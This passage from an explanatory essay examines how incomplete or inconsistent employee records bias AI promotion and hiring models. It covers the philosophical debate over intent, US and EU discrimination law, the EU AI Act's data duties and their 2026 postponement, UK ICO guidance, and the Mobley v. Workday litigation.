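Premise 2 requires only that the records be one of the causes, which an auditor can check by rescoring people on corrected records. Blaming the model or the objective doesn't excuse the chain, because it chose those too. The distinction between the records and the model matters much more when one company kept the records and another built the model.

### What better records would cost

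How much an organisation "could have known" depends on the kind of fault in its data. The chain could have found the missing appraisals in an afternoon by counting appraisals by contract type. To detect the double standard in ratings of potential, Benson and colleagues needed data on how thousands of employees later performed. Premise 3 is therefore easier to establish for missing records than for biased judgements.

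Barocas and Selbst accept that richer data can be expensive, and that an organisation may have a legitimate reason to stop collecting it. But the chain needn't bring every file up to the standard of Carol's. On the earlier assumptions, someone with a single appraisal of 680 has about a one in four chance of being good enough for promotion, compared with about one in twenty for someone with a single appraisal of 600. Only about a tenth of the staff with one appraisal score at least as high as Denise but don't pass, and giving those people a second appraisal would catch many of the worst mistakes. An employer that refuses to do even this will find it hard to use cost as a defence.

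Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because better records require closer observation. Managers would have to watch part-timers more per hour worked to describe them as fully as full-timers, and some people have sparse records by choice. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, weighs the benefit of fewer errors about a minority against the risk that extra data pose to the same people's other rights. It concludes that the extra data are likely to be appropriate if the organisation can show that they are genuinely useful for protecting minorities.

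That condition rules out many cases. When Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their credit models, the unexplained part of the accuracy gap did not shrink, so a lender that collected those records to be fairer would have intruded on its poorer applicants' privacy for little benefit. A lender also can't fill the gaps in a credit bureau's files, so premise 3 may be true of the bureau but false of the lender.

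### Whether discrimination requires intent

Some philosophers would reject premise 4. Matt Cavanagh, in *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002), argues that people who object to how jobs are distributed by race and sex are objecting to an effect that other causes could equally produce, and shouldn't call it discrimination. Denise's story partly supports him. Her loss is the same whether or not other women share it, so the pattern can't be what makes it bad for her. On this view, she has the same complaint as a man with a lazy manager.

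But the man can expect better luck with his next manager, whereas Denise will meet the same rule at every round of promotions while she works part-time. Each missed promotion will also weaken the record her next employer reads. Intent is also a poor guide to who should act. Nobody at the chain has any intentions regarding women, so if only intent counts, nobody has to look at the files, and the chain is safest if it never does. Whether to call this discrimination is partly a question of vocabulary. The question that matters to Denise is whether the chain has a duty to fix the files, and Cavanagh's argument leaves that open.

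An organisation can know that its data disadvantages a group without intending to discriminate. If an audit reported the gap and management ignored it to save money, the chain would be more blameworthy, but it still wouldn't be aiming to hold women back. The US Supreme Court made this distinction for constitutional cases in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), when it held that a legislature intends to discriminate only if it acts "because of" the effect on a group and not merely "in spite of" it.

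Another defence accepts that effects matter but holds that a decision-maker who weighs the best available evidence correctly treats everyone fairly. Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends many such decisions, arguing that all decisions rely on generalisations and that a sound generalisation isn't unfair just because it misjudges some people. The chain could add that a man with Denise's file would also have scored 636, and that if it promoted everyone with such a file, about three-quarters of them would not be good enough.

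This is a good reason not to promote people on thin files alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the files thin. The chain's own managers failed to write the appraisals, and an organisation can't use a gap in its knowledge as an excuse when it created the gap and could fill it with little effort. So the best-evidence defence fails when premise 3 is true and the organisation kept the records itself.

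The defence is much stronger when someone else kept the records, but Deborah Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) gives a reason against relying on them in some of these cases. If an earlier injustice caused someone's disadvantage, a person who acts on that disadvantage compounds the injustice, and has some reason not to, even if innocent of the original wrong. A lender would have such a reason if an applicant's credit file was thin because of unjust refusals in the past, though it would have to weigh that reason against the cost of mistaken loans. The reason does not apply if the file is thin merely because the applicant is 19.

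### How the law divides the argument

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of sex, race or another protected trait, while disparate impact means that a neutral rule has an unequal effect. The European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. If a manager skipped Denise's appraisals because she was a woman, that would be disparate treatment. Her complaint about the model would be a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent.

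American and European courts ask roughly the questions in the four premises, but they require different parties to prove the answers. The table compares Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, with the usual European test.

| Question | US, Title VII | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice put a group at a disadvantage? | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves facts that suggest it |
| Is the practice justified? | Employer proves that it is job-related and a business necessity | Organisation proves that it serves a legitimate aim proportionately |
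| Was there a less discriminatory alternative? | Claimant proves it, and that the employer refused to adopt it | Organisation has to show that milder means would not have done |

The last question matters most when records are bad. In the United States, Denise would have to show that a workable alternative existed, although the chain knows far more about its files than she does. In Europe, the chain would have to justify relying on the files as they were.

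Barocas and Selbst expected many models to survive the American test because they are built to predict job-related outcomes, and a model that does so looks like a business necessity. A claimant's main remaining argument is then that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and better records are an obvious candidate. Title VII also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so the chain could not simply add 30 points to women's estimates. It could ask for a second appraisal of everyone with a thin file and a high score without raising that problem.

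### European Union law

The EU's race equality directive of 2000 forbids neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It covers work, healthcare, social protection and services such as loans. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work, so an older borrower with poor records has to rely on national law.

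A 1989 ruling by the European Court of Justice helps people who cannot see how an organisation reached its decisions. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid individual supplements on criteria its staff could not identify, and women earned less than men on average. The court held that when a pay system is this opaque, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. A court might extend this reasoning to an employer whose files are too inconsistent to explain why some staff were promoted and others were not, but that would be a new step.

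These rules apply after someone has suffered a disadvantage. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the data used in "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, promotion, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must track where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting them. They must also state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps against those they find.

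Article 10 doesn't mention consistency. The chain's northern and southern stores each recorded lateness correctly by their own rule, so a developer could call both sets of records free of errors. The duty to state what the data measure should expose the problem, but only if someone asks the stores how they recorded lateness.

No one has to comply with these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools. For systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A type of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

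The same regulation makes it easier to find out whether a system disadvantages a group. Its new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
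- The organisation limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or sees them.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

The National Law Review reported that EU data protection bodies advised in January that processing sensitive data to look for bias should remain limited to what is "strictly necessary", and the final text includes those words. Article 4a permits organisations outside the high-risk developers' duty to do this processing, but the regulation expressly states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. Sex and age are not in the sensitive categories, so an employer never needed Article 4a to compare men with women.

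### Guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test for indirect discrimination. The ICO's guidance covers a separate duty to handle personal data fairly, which an organisation breaches if its AI system leads to unjust discrimination. The guidance doesn't interpret the Equality Act, and it warns that complying with either data protection law or equality law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

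The ICO uses "bias" for a feature of decision-making and "discrimination" for the adverse effects that result, so discrimination in its sense doesn't require intent. In its main example, a bank finds that its model gives women lower credit scores. This appears discriminatory, but may still be lawful under equality law if using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ICO lists bias in how people measure, label or aggregate variables among the possible causes.

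An annex to the guidance, ICO (2023), warns that a model's results can be unfair if its label is less accurate for some groups. It says that data sets should be accurate, complete and representative of the purpose, and tells organisations to check whether they rely on a proxy label, such as performance reviews.

UK law has no condition written specifically for testing AI systems with sensitive data, so an organisation must rely on a more general one. In the guidance's example, an employer asks a sample of applicants about their religion to check a CV-scoring system, and relies on a provision for monitoring equality of opportunity.

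People also have the right to get inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. Denise could use this right to ask the chain to add to her file, but she would first have to learn that the file contained little information and that she had missed a promotion because of it.

### Federal and state law in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the 1978 hiring guidelines.

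Title VII remains in force. The order binds federal agencies, but job applicants can still sue, and courts must still apply the statute. For AI, the immediate loss may also be smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that even before the order the commission had never itself brought a case against an employer's use of AI. The greater loss is probably in investigation, since an agency can demand records that a rejected applicant doesn't know exist.

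Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the related data for four years, which would have preserved the kind of evidence the Barcelona audit lacked. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law may change less than it appears to, because blaming the software was already a weak defence to claims that don't require intent.

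### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a case that may decide how US law treats vendors. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's screening tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data.

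In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Workday argued that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin held that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She asked Workday's lawyers to consider a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agency liability nobody would be. Bad training data don't usually create this gap in liability, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing the cause. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims proceed.

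In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, for example because a tool trains on each employer's staff. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court did not see this as an obstacle at this stage, since the alleged common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. The objection will matter more at trial. If training on each employer's records changes how the tool works, it could be fair at one company and biased at another, as the pymetrics models were.

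Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin declined in June to dismiss the allegation that Workday's software treats signs such as breaks in employment as proxies for disability. HR Dive, a trade publication, adds that the plaintiff concerned has asthma and has survived cancer. A CV may accurately record a year out of work for treatment, but that year may mean something different from a year out of work for another reason. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

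The plaintiffs still lack much of the evidence they would need for premise 2. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated them (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A vendor may therefore know from its own tests whether its tool disadvantages a group, and lawfully keep the results from the people who say it does. The plaintiffs allege age discrimination, but the data that Workday did hand over contain no ages, so their expert could not analyse age.

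On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

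Comparing applicants' accounts of employers with and without the feature is weak evidence of its effect, because most job applications fail everywhere. Suppose 3% of applications succeed without the feature and 2% with it. Most people would describe the two sets of employers similarly, although the feature had cut their chances by a third. Detecting that difference would require complete records of who applied, whom the tools scored and what happened next.

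The hearing on both motions is on March 9, 2027. Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

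### Who answers for bad records

Under US law, an employer can't escape liability by outsourcing its hiring, and a vendor that takes over part of the hiring may be liable too. California law goes further. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin's June ruling held Workday directly responsible for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers were liable.

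The AI Act divides responsibility differently. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed under its own name, is responsible for the training data. The deployer, which uses the system, must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. A retail chain that trains a model on its own files is both provider and deployer. These duties don't replace discrimination law, under which Denise would bring her claim against her employer. In the UK, the ICO advises organisations that buy a system to ask which groups the developer trained it on, what bias has been found and what fairness tests exist.

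Suppose the chain had bought its model from a vendor that trained it on other companies' well-kept records. The vendor could say that the model works on complete records, and the chain could say that it did not know the model gave lower scores to people with incomplete ones. Premise 3 suggests dividing the blame according to who could most easily have prevented each failure. The chain could most easily have kept the appraisals, and the vendor could most easily have warned its customers how the model treats missing ones. A vendor that gave no warning would have a weak case for blaming the chain's records.

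The vendor has the model and the chain has the staff records, so each company may need the other's help to test the system. In the EU, Article 4a forbids the chain from passing its employees' ethnicity data to the vendor, so the chain would probably have to run the vendor's model itself and compare the results by group.
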